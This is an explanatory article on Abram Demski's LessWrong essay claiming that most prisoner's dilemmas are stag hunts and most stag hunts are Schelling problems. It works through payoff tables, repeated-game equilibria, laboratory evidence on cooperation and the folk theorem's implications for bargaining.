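# Demski's argument that most prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts and most stag hunts are Schelling problems

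## What does Demski claim, and which games does he compare?

*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* is an essay on why people fail to cooperate, which Abram Demski posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, on 14 September 2020. Demski argues that most situations people describe as prisoner's dilemmas are really games that the same players play repeatedly, or in which they can enforce a deal, and that cooperation in such games can last. But there are usually several ways to cooperate, and different people do better under different ones, so the main difficulty is agreeing on one.

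The games in the title come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could improve it for one player without making another worse off. An outcome can have either property without the other, and Demski's argument depends on how the two are related in each game. Some games have several equilibria, and game theorists call the question of which one the players will reach equilibrium selection.

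### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard story, in the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), has two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. A robber who confesses while the accomplice stays silent goes free, and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges. Silence is the cooperative move and confession is defection. With numbers for the payoffs, Alice's first in each cell, the game looks like this:

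| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice gets one more point by defecting whatever Bob does, 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Bob is in the same position, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, since both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The lopsided outcomes are Pareto-optimal because any change would leave the lone defector worse off. Trust doesn't help, because Alice would score higher by defecting even if she were certain that Bob would cooperate.

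### The stag hunt

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which men hunting a deer must each keep to their post and a hare runs past one of them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), fills in what Rousseau left open. Anyone can catch a hare alone, nobody can catch a stag alone, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. (Writers on LessWrong usually say "rabbit".)

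| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alice hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best reply to a stag hunter is now to hunt stag (4 against 3), and the best reply to a hare hunter is to hunt hare (2 against 0). Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, but only the joint stag hunt is Pareto-optimal. Alice's best choice depends on the probability p that she thinks Bob will hunt stag. Hunting stag brings her 4p on average, while hunting hare brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so stag is better only when p is above two thirds. At even odds she expects 2 from the stag and 2.5 from the hare, which is why game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. Skyrms mostly works with a version in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, which puts the threshold at 75 per cent. He also counts the game in the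 table as a stag hunt, where a lone hare hunter does a little better because no one else is hunting hare.

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the order of two payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (3 versus 2) but less in the stag hunt (3 versus 4). In the stag hunt, then, a player's only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will cooperate.

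### Schelling Pub

Schelling Pub is Demski's example of a Schelling problem, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. The name comes from Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A Schelling point is an option that people converge on without talking, because each expects the others to expect it. In the example, Alice and Bob want to meet at a pub and must each pick one. Alice's favourite is the Xavier and Bob's is the Yggdrasil. Each values their favourite at double the other pub, and company makes either pub ten times as good. Demski's table, again with Alice's payoff first, follows from those proportions:

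| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes to the Xavier | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Alice goes to the Yggdrasil | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Meeting at either pub is a Nash equilibrium, since a friend who went to the other pub would drink alone. Each is also Pareto-optimal, because one friend would lose ten points if they both switched. The friends disagree about which equilibrium is best, but neither gains by letting the other down, and neither pub is the riskier choice, whereas hunting stag is riskier than hunting hare.

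Demski lists as an important feature of this game that all its Nash equilibria are Pareto-optimal. This is true of the two pure equilibria, in which both friends go to the same pub, but not of the third, mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Suppose Bob goes to the Yggdrasil with probability q. Alice's expected payoff is then 20(1 − q) + 2q, or 20 − 18q, at the Xavier and (1 − q) + 10q, or 1 + 9q, at the Yggdrasil. She will choose at random only if the two are equal, which happens at q = 19/27, or about 70 per cent. The same calculation for Bob has Alice going to the Xavier with probability 19/27. So each friend picks their own favourite about seven times in ten, and they meet with probability 2 × 19/27 × 8/27, or about 42 per cent. Each has an expected payoff of about 7.3, so both would do better by meeting at either pub, since even the friend who likes that pub less would get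 10.

The slip does not weaken Demski's argument. He argues that the friends may not reach an equilibrium at all. If they play once, they do not know which one to aim for, and if they play repeatedly, one of them may put up with a bad evening to change the other's habits. Even if they reach the mixed equilibrium, they will miss each other more often than not.

A commenter on the post suggested distinguishing the three games by what the players could achieve by talking beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, talking achieves little because neither player has much reason to keep a promise. In the stag hunt, it should be enough because both players want the same outcome. In Schelling Pub, the friends would keep an agreement once they made it, but they would still have to settle on a pub.

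### Where the argument came from

The idea in the first half of Demski's title has a precedent in philosophy. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, argued that the stag hunt deserved the attention that social philosophers were giving to the prisoner's dilemma. He reasoned that life without a social contract must be an equilibrium, or people would easily leave it, and that life under one must be an equilibrium too, or it would not last. This makes the choice between them a stag hunt, because the better equilibrium is risky to attempt alone. Skyrms found smaller examples in Hume, such as two men in a boat who get nowhere unless both row. He also took from Hobbes and Hume the point that an apparent prisoner's dilemma can be a stag hunt, because players who will meet again have a future to consider.

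The idea came to LessWrong through people's frustration with group projects. *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"*, a 2019 post, builds on an example by fellow LessWrong writer Duncan Sabien. Five hunters each put in 5 points to hunt a stag worth 50, which they share, so each gains 5. Hunting rabbit takes 1 point and brings in 3, a gain of 2. If one of the five quietly hunts rabbit instead, the stag escapes and the other four each lose 4.4 points (the 5 they put in, minus a fifth of the rabbit). A hunter who started with 5 points is left with 0.6, too little even to hunt rabbit. People with small reserves therefore have good reason to stick to rabbit, and the post advises anyone with an ambitious plan to assume that they will until everybody has visibly signed up.

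In the post's office example, colleagues agreed that a weekly philosophy meeting mattered but could not agree on how to run it. One wanted the conversation to stay on course, while another needed it to wander so that he could think. The post treats having shared conversational norms as the stag and everyone doing as they please as the rabbit. But the situation is already a Schelling problem, because the colleagues were arguing over which norms to have.

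Demski commented under that post that Skyrms was right, and that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts because some means of enforcement is available. He had in mind traps in which competition drives people to sacrifice things they all value, which the forum calls Moloch after *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). His 2020 post expands the comment and adds the second half of the title. Demski credits some of the ideas to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and names as inspiration a then-recent series on Moloch by Zvi Mowshowitz, probably the one that opens with *Moloch Hasn't Won*. That essay retells Alexander's fourteen scenarios as cases of people caught in bad equilibria, the first of which is two players who keep defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

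Demski quotes a speculation, which the blogger Sarah Constantin heard from a friend, that people treat games played once as the normal case because they lived for decades under the threat of nuclear war. The early history only partly fits this. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, did work on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 1950 experiment had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in succession. The single choice came with the story of the prisoners, which Albert Tucker devised to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

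The post's title has changed along with its name for the third game. Demski first called the game Battle of the Sexes, the usual textbook name, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. A commenter who had been recommending the post found that people expected it to be about gender, and suggested another existing name, Bach or Stravinsky. Demski invented Schelling Pub instead, and later dropped "Pub" from the title. He wrote that the post needed "a major re-write" and that he might have picked the wrong central narrative, since he could have asked what people mean by a coordination problem. The forum's editors reprinted the post in a collection called *The Carving of Reality*. *Book Launch*, their 2023 announcement of the collection, lists it among the 43 essays.

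### The argument in five steps

After readers said they had trouble following, Demski added a summary near the top. In paraphrase:

1. Most prisoner's dilemmas are iterated.
2. An iterated game is a different game from the single round. Players choose among ways of reacting to what has happened, they care about future payoffs as well as present ones, and the equilibria change.
3. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma no Pareto-optimal outcome is an equilibrium. In the iterated game some are.
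4. A stag hunt has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium and another that is much worse. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has both as well, so it resembles a stag hunt.
5. The iterated prisoner's dilemma also has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, which favour different players. Players who hold out for different ones can end up defecting against each other for good, which leaves them worse off than a deal would have. In this the game resembles Schelling Pub.

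He adds that the folk theorem, a result about how many outcomes patient players can sustain, suggests that most iterated games are like this.

"Resembles" in steps 4 and 5 means that, on Demski's account, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt share a pattern in their equilibria. One reader restated the claim as the two games being "isomorphic", which would mean that they have the same structure throughout. Their structures differ because a hunter in the table above has two strategies, while a strategy in an iterated game can be any rule that turns the history so far into a next move. The title concerns situations that people have labelled prisoner's dilemmas when "stag hunt" describes them better, so it is consistent with the definitions, under which no game can be both.

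The comparison with Schelling Pub also needs a safe option to be added, because a stag hunter can always hunt hares but neither pub is a safe choice. Demski says that he has been assuming a safe option, and that it does not follow so directly from the folk theorem. He therefore describes the full comparison as a stag hunt with several stags, or as Schelling Pub with the option of staying home. If an evening at home is worth 5 to each friend, both staying home is an equilibrium, because going out alone brings at most 2. Both would still do better by meeting at either pub. This game has both the risk of the stag hunt and the friends' disagreement over which pub is better.

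Steps 2 to 5 are formal claims about which equilibria certain games have. A reader can check them by calculation once the assumptions are stated, such as whether the players know which round will be the last. Step 1 is empirical, and the word "most" makes both halves of the title empirical too. To separate the two kinds of claim, a LessWrong reviewer writing as AllAmericanBreakfast described three types of game: those with no Pareto-optimal equilibrium, those with one alongside a worse equilibrium, and those with several that benefit different players. Mathematics can be used to sort games into these groups, but not to determine how often each type occurs in real life.

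Demski gives reasons for both claims but does not count cases. To support the claim that most prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts, he names four things that can make cooperation stable: the game repeats, reputations follow the players, the players can sign enforceable contracts, or they know a good deal about how the others think. The five-step summary mentions only repetition, but a situation that never recurs could still fit his claim if one of the other three conditions held. To support the claim that most stag hunts are Schelling problems, he observes that groups usually have many stags to choose from, each attractive to different members. A group whose members all ranked the stags in the same order would be in a plain stag hunt, and Demski claims such groups are the exception.

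## Does repeating a prisoner's dilemma turn it into a stag hunt?

Demski describes four ways a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt: repetition, reputation, contracts and knowledge of how others think. The effect of repetition is the easiest to calculate. Each makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium, but none removes the bad equilibrium, and no single player can move everyone to the good one. A player who expects the others to punish cooperation may do best by going along with them, which Demski compares to hunting rabbit.

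### Grim trigger against constant defection

Suppose Alice and Bob play the dilemma from the first section repeatedly, with the same payoffs in every round. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or five rounds when δ = 0.8.

Let each player choose between only two strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The alternative is to defect in every round. When the two meet, the grim player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while the defector gets 3 and then 1. Dividing each player's expected total by the expected number of rounds gives these averages per round:

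| | Bob plays grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays grim trigger | 2, 2 | δ, 3 − 2δ |
| Alice always defects | 3 − 2δ, δ | 1, 1 |

If Bob plays grim trigger, Alice gets 2 by doing the same and 3 − 2δ by always defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. If Bob always defects, Alice gets 1 by always defecting and only δ by playing grim trigger, so mutual defection is an equilibrium however long the game is likely to last. Above δ = 1/2, the payoffs have the same order as in a stag hunt. At δ = 0.8, for example, Alice gets 2 if both play grim trigger, 1.4 if only she always defects, 1 if both always defect, and 0.8 if only Bob always defects.

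As in the stag hunt, Alice's best choice depends on the probability p she assigns to Bob cooperating. Her average payoff is 2p + δ(1 − p) from grim trigger and (3 − 2δ)p + (1 − p) from defection, so grim trigger is better when p is above (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 25 per cent at δ = 0.8, 67 per cent at δ = 0.6 and 100 per cent at δ = 1/2.

Skyrms did this calculation in 2001 with δ = 0.6 and one-round payoffs that were each 1 higher than those above. He added up the payoffs over the whole game instead of averaging them, and got 7.5 for each of two grim players, 5 for each of two defectors, and, when a grim player meets a defector, 4 for the grim player and 7 for the defector. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change the game, so Alice again needs to be two-thirds sure of Bob. Skyrms offered the calculation as an exact version of Hobbes's reply to the Foole, a character in *Leviathan* who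 thinks it can be reasonable to break a covenant. On Hobbes's view, the Foole reasons correctly about the wrong game, because he leaves out the future. Skyrms added that this reply can persuade a fool only if he believes that the people he deals with are not fools too, so anyone who plays it safe will still defect.

### Risk dominance

In the first section, hunting hare was risk-dominant because it did better when the other player was equally likely to hunt stag or hare. By the same test, cooperation is risk-dominant here when (1 − δ)/δ is below 1/2, which happens when δ is above 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player with no idea what the other will do should defect.

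Risk dominance also matters for how populations behave over time. Skyrms describes models in which people mostly adopt whatever strategy is doing well but occasionally pick one at random. If the random choices are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. In his stag hunt, that equilibrium is hunting hare, which he calls bad news for the social contract. In the repeated dilemma with δ above 2/3, the same result favours cooperation.

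Real players have far more than two strategies, but Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, explain why comparing grim trigger with constant defection is still a good test of how risky cooperation is. Any strategy that starts by cooperating loses at least the first round to a constant defector, and grim trigger loses only that round. All of these strategies do equally well against another cooperative strategy. So if grim trigger is too risky, every other strategy that starts by cooperating is too. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that cooperation in repeated dilemmas is "often implausible" even where it is an equilibrium, because every cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominated over a significant range of payoffs and continuation probabilities.

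### How risky is this stag?

Demski concedes that the repeated game doesn't sound much like a stag hunt when players can use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses one point in the first round and nothing afterwards, as grim trigger does. At δ = 0.8, its average payoff is 0.8 instead of 1, whereas the lone stag hunter in the first section gets 0 instead of 2. The repeated game is more like a hunt in which you can go after rabbits as soon as you see that your partner hasn't turned up.

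How closely the repeated game resembles a stag hunt depends on δ. When δ is 0.6, Alice needs to be as sure of Bob as in the first section's stag hunt. When it is 0.95, she should try cooperating if she thinks there is even a 6 per cent chance that he will. In a long relationship with these payoffs, the fear of being the only one to cooperate is therefore a weak reason to keep defecting. If two people do keep defecting, something else is probably causing it.

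### Can a promise settle it?

The commenter who compared the three games by what talking could achieve thought talking should be enough in a stag hunt. Robert Aumann had given a reason to doubt this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players get 9 each if both choose B and 7 each if both choose A. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A player who intends to choose A still wants the other to choose B, since 8 is better than 7. Players will therefore promise B whether or not they intend to choose it, so the promise conveys no information.

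The argument applies to the stag hunt in the first section, where a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 otherwise. It also applies to the repeated dilemma, where a constant defector does better against a grim player than against another defector. It does not apply to the version Skyrms mostly uses, in which a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced a choice in writing before both players chose. The senders announced B 315 times out of 330. They kept their word 94 per cent of the time, and the receivers chose B just as often after a B message. Without messages, 35 per cent of choices were B. But when both players knew that the sender had chosen before writing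 the message, an announcement of B led to B 52 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result without messages.

Charness also ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of all choices were defections. This supports the commenter's distinction between the two games. But talking does not always work so well in a stag hunt. Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose results Charness reports, let both players send messages at the same time in a game of Aumann's type. Players announced B 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time. When they could not communicate, they chose it 19 per cent of the time.

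### Games with a last round

In his review of Demski's post, AllAmericanBreakfast objected that cooperation breaks down if the players know when the game will end. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round they have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument also works if they know only that the game can't go past some particular round. People die, so every game between people has such a limit, and the reviewer concluded that perfectly rational people should defect throughout. He suggested that people might cooperate anyway because they treat a very long time as forever.

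Vanessa Kosoy, another LessWrong writer, made two points in reply. One was that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown, as it is when each round is followed by another with probability δ. This is the standard assumption, but it does not account for mortality, because there is always some chance of another thousand rounds.

Her other point was that in a long game of known length T, cooperation is very nearly an equilibrium. Alice can gain at most one point against a grim player, by defecting only in the last round, which is an average of 1/T per round. In a game of 100 rounds, she would raise her average from 2 to 2.01. Players who make small mistakes or ignore so small a gain can keep cooperating. This covers people with bounded lives, but it is a weaker result, since a player who does pursue the last hundredth of a point will start the unravelling.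 The reviewer accepted the correction and withdrew his more exotic explanations.

Experiments suggest that how a repeated dilemma ends affects cooperation. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared dilemmas that ended at random with dilemmas of fixed length, and found more cooperation with random endings even when the expected length was the same. In games of fixed length, cooperation typically collapses near the end, but it does not usually unravel all the way back to the first round, as it would among perfectly rational players.

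### What people do in repeated dilemmas

The largest body of evidence comes from Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They pooled 15 papers' data on 2,415 people, who made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability (including zero, for one-shot games). The participants knew the payoffs and the chance of another round. When a game ended they started a new one, usually with a different partner, and so gained experience. The survey concentrates on the first round of each game, because later choices depend on what has already happened. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in that round:

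| Mutual cooperation is | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

People learn to defect when cooperation is not an equilibrium, and only about half cooperate when it is, even after plenty of practice. The survey finds that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as often as in one-shot dilemmas. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise found that a critical value of δ stricter than the one for equilibrium strongly predicted cooperation.

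Cooperation can be an equilibrium and still be rare, as one experiment in the survey shows. It used δ = 0.75 and the same temptation to defect as in Alice and Bob's dilemma, but the loss from cooperating alone was eight times as large. Cooperation is still an equilibrium from δ = 1/2 upwards, because two grim players never suffer that loss. But a player needs to be 80 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before risking it, and very few people cooperated. Another experiment used δ = 0.875, with both the temptation and the loss a third of Alice and Bob's. There the required confidence is about 5 per cent, and cooperation was very high.

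Even when cooperation is risk dominant, most people may not cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation rates only where the required confidence was well below one half. Their results support the first half of Demski's title, because people respond to how sure they need to be of one another, as they would in a stag hunt, and don't always reach a good equilibrium when one is available. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their last partner had opened that way, even though they were usually playing someone new.

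In one experiment in the survey, Dreber and colleagues had 22 people play exactly Alice and Bob's game at δ = 0.75. An estimated 40 per cent played tit for tat, 21 per cent played grim trigger, 30 per cent always defected, and 9 per cent defected first and then copied the other player. At that δ, Alice would need to be only one-third sure that her partner was ready to cooperate from the start, and about 61 per cent were. Against this mix, grim trigger would average about 1.5 points a round and constant defection about 1.3, so the constant defectors earned less by playing safe. Across the experiments with such estimates in the survey, tit for tat, grim trigger and constant defection usually account for most of what people do, so the two-strategy table is a reasonable simplification.

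### Strangers, hidden moves and large groups

Repetition cannot help in a dilemma that really happens only once, but some choices that look like single events can be divided into smaller steps. A reader who reviewed Demski's post pointed out that countries do not have to give up their nuclear weapons all at once. Each can reduce its arsenal a little, check that the others have done the same, and then continue.

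Grim trigger and tit for tat also rely on the players seeing each other's moves. Suppose Bob plays grim trigger but notices each of Alice's defections only with probability d. If she always defects, she gets 3 per round until he notices and 1 per round after that. Cooperating is at least as good for her only if d is at least (1 − δ)/δ, the same expression as before. Bob therefore has to notice at least a quarter of her defections at δ = 0.8, and at least two-thirds at δ = 0.6.

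Punishment is harder still when partners keep changing. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) divided 140 students into groups of ten and paired them anonymously at random in every round. After each round, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing. One of the dilemmas used Alice and Bob's payoffs multiplied by ten. With a fixed partner, a player would need only 20 per cent confidence to cooperate in that game. When partners change, a player can punish a defector only by defecting against later partners until defection has spread through the group. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium under these rules, but the students cooperated more in a stag hunt than in the dilemma, whichever they played first. No group that had settled on full cooperation in the stag hunt went on to cooperate fully in the dilemma.

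Large groups are a problem even for a true stag hunt. David Manheim builds on Demski's argument in *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation*, published on his blog *Exploring Cooperation* on 20 October 2024. He thinks stag hunts work because they need only about a dozen people. With hundreds, at least one is much more likely to fail, and since everybody knows this, they are less willing to try. If each hunter independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying at their post, the chance that all of a hunter's companions stay is about 90 per cent in a party of twelve. In a party of a hundred it is 37 per cent, well short of the two-thirds that the first section's stag hunt requires.

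Hume made the same observation about draining a meadow, which two neighbours can agree to do but a thousand people cannot. Charness reports that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found this pattern in a 1990 laboratory experiment, in which small fixed groups settled on the best equilibrium of a coordination game and large ones failed to. Group size is less of an obstacle when a project can survive a few deserters. Manheim argues that groups depend more on formal enforcement as they grow. Neighbours can raise a barn together because they know and will remember who helped, while a country pays for its schools through taxes and can jail people who refuse to pay.

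## Why might players who want to cooperate fail to agree on how?

Two people who expect to deal with each other for a long time need only a little confidence in each other before cooperation is worth the risk. They can still fail, because a long relationship makes many deals possible and they may not want the same one. In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Demski concludes that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems". A bargaining problem is a game, such as Schelling Pub, with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. Demski argues that once people agree on a solution, they can usually enforce it through social norms or government. Agreeing is harder, and it gets harder as more people take part.

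### The folk theorem

Demski expects many possible deals because of the folk theorem, a general version of which Robert Aumann proved in 1959. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) applies the theorem to a dilemma with the same payoffs as Alice and Bob's. If they play forever and care only about their average payoffs, every pair of averages the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome, as long as neither is below 1. Each player can get at least 1 by defecting in every round, so neither has a reason to accept less.

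Real players usually care less about the future than about the present. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that the theorem still holds for any two players who are patient enough. With three or more players, the game must also meet a technical condition. In their proof, the players follow an agreed pattern until someone departs from it. Both then hold each other's payoffs down as far as they can for a fixed number of rounds, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting, before returning to the pattern. If a player skips the punishment, another one begins.

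As before, the players also have to see each other's moves and must not know which round will be the last.

### Which deals can last?

Demski illustrates the theorem with a diagram of how often each player cooperates. Suppose Alice cooperates in a fraction p of the rounds and Bob in a fraction q. In their dilemma, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, compared with the 1 point each that they get when both defect. Their average payoffs are therefore:

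- Alice: 1 + 2q − p
- Bob: 1 + 2p − q

Patient players can enforce any deal that gives both of them more than 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Suppose Alice cooperates in a fraction p of rounds and Bob in a fraction q. Alice gets more than 1 when q is above p/2, and Bob does when p is above q/2, so neither will cooperate more than twice as often as the other. Half of all possible combinations of p and q meet both conditions. Some of these deals are very poor, such as what Demski calls mutual blackmail. Alice and Bob might each cooperate in 5 per cent of rounds, for an average payoff of 1.05, and threaten to stop altogether if the other does any less.

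Alice and Bob would both gain by cooperating more, unless one of them already cooperates all the time. The Pareto-optimal deals are therefore those in which at least one player always cooperates (p or q is 1). The enforceable deals among these range from a payoff of almost 2.5 for Alice and just over 1 for Bob to the reverse, with 2 each in the middle.

In Demski's example of extortion, Alice cooperates two-thirds of the time and threatens never to cooperate again unless Bob always does. She averages 2⅓ points per round and he averages 1⅓. Bob does better by submitting than by defecting forever, but he has to be patient. If Alice defects in every third round, Bob is most tempted to break the deal in the round before she defects, when he could take 3 points and then get 1 per round for the rest of the game. He will keep the deal only if the continuation probability δ is at least about 0.83,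 whereas full cooperation requires only 1/2.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the range of enforceable deals grows with the value of cooperation. If cooperating gave the other player 1.1 points instead of 2, nobody would cooperate more than 1.1 times as often as their partner. If it gave 10 points, a player might accept cooperating ten times as often. When cooperation is worth more, players have more reason to reach a deal, but also more possible deals to disagree over.

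### Incompatible demands

Suppose Bob makes the same demand as Alice. Each offers to cooperate two-thirds of the time, insists that the other always cooperate, and plays grim trigger. Each soon sees the other fall short, so they both defect forever and get 1 per round. Either could have had 1⅓ by accepting the other's terms. If both had ignored the shortfall and kept cooperating two-thirds of the time, they would have had 1⅔ each.

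If both yield instead, both cooperate all the time, because neither has any reason to punish the other for cooperating more than the terms require. Leaving out the first few rounds, the average payoffs are:

| | Bob insists | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| Alice insists | 1, 1 | 2⅓, 1⅓ |
| Alice yields | 1⅓, 2⅓ | 2, 2 |

This differs slightly from Schelling Pub, where two friends who both give way each go to the other's favourite pub and miss each other. Game theorists call the game in the table Chicken. It has two equilibria in which exactly one player yields, and a mixed one in which each insists half the time, so a quarter of pairs both insist and defect forever.

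Thomas Schelling explained why people would risk this. A bargainer can gain by making it impossible to back down, like a general who burns the bridges behind his troops or a politician who makes a promise that would be embarrassing to break. Grim trigger is also an irreversible commitment. The tactic works if only one side uses it, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that two conflicting irreversible commitments can lead to a harmful disagreement.

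### Why "Moloch is the Folk Theorem"

The folk theorem implies that repeated games have many bad equilibria alongside the good ones. Demski argues that these games have no force pulling players towards defection, although "Moloch", the forum's name for destructive competition, can suggest one.

Jessica Taylor's 2023 dialogue *Hell is game theory folk theorems* gives an extreme example of this. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings. They all want it as cool as possible, yet they all choose 99. If anyone chooses less, everyone chooses 100 in the next round, and anyone who refuses to join in this punishment triggers another round of it. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round and raises it by one degree in the next. Nobody gains by rebelling alone,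 so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Several commenters found the example absurd. One pointed out that just two rebels could break the equilibrium. If both kept their dials at 30 while the other 98 punished them at 100, the temperature would be 98.6, which is still better than 99. The commenter expected people with such fully aligned interests to cooperate. The folk theorem shows which outcomes could last if everyone expected them, but not how likely those outcomes are. It also gives Demski's argument only limited support, because the existence of many good equilibria does not prove that people have trouble choosing one.

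The theorem also doesn't guarantee the safe option that Demski's comparison with the stag hunt needs. Alice and Bob have one, because always defecting guarantees a payoff of 1 and cooperating with a defector yields less. But the prisoners don't, since anyone who sets their dial to 99 could still face 100 degrees if the others raised theirs.

### Taking improvements and holding out

Demski thinks grim trigger makes agreement harder than it has to be, because players must guess each other's terms quickly and can't experiment. More forgiving strategies give players time to find a deal. Players using these strategies can also accept Pareto improvements, changes that help at least one player and hurt neither. For example, if both are cooperating half the time, they can agree to always cooperate, which raises each player's average payoff from 1.5 to 2.

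But a player who accepts every such improvement is easy to exploit. Starting from mutual defection, Alice can propose that she cooperate half the time and Bob always. Her payoff rises from 1 to 2.5 while his stays at 1, or rises slightly if she offers to cooperate a little more often. Bob would much prefer the reverse, in which she always cooperates and he does so half the time. But switching to that arrangement wouldn't be a Pareto improvement, because Alice would lose 1.5 points. If Bob wants a better share, he has to refuse at the start, even though both of them then keep defecting for now.

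Political scientists had studied this problem long before Demski's post. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that almost every attempt at international cooperation involves both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, because governments must first agree on a treaty and then enforce it. He therefore objected to asking which of the two a given problem was. He also noted in a footnote that, by the folk theorem, practically any infinitely repeated game that mixes common and conflicting interests can be a bargaining problem.

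In Fearon's model, two governments prefer different treaties. Each holds out until one gives in, and both lose out while there is no treaty. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with grim trigger to enforce the treaty they chose. The more the governments care about the future, the more treaties they can enforce, including more lopsided ones. But caring about the future also makes its preferred treaty more valuable to each government, so they hold out longer. In one of his examples, each government loses five times as much from a year without a treaty as it would gain from a year under its preferred treaty rather than the other. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium. By the same formula, they would take two years at 5 per cent.

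Patience therefore makes it less risky to start cooperating and more tempting to hold out for better terms. The second effect is less certain, because Fearon's model allows only two treaties. In most models where bargainers can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, they agree at once, but in some models where they are unsure of those costs, they still delay.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

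Demski's answer to exploitation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair.

His example is a four-round dilemma in which the players can make binding agreements. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose the other player offers a deal that gives you 9 and them 14. Yudkowsky would refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because if other players could predict that you would accept, they would never offer you more.

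Suppose the other player sincerely believes that 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. Accepting would reward them for having that belief. But you could both settle for 10 for you and 11 for them. That gives them less than the 12 they would have had under your idea of fairness, so they gain nothing by disagreeing with you. They can accept for the same reason, since you get less than the 11 you would have had under theirs. To find such a deal, each player lists the deal they consider fair, followed by deals that are worse for both, and they look for one that is on both lists.

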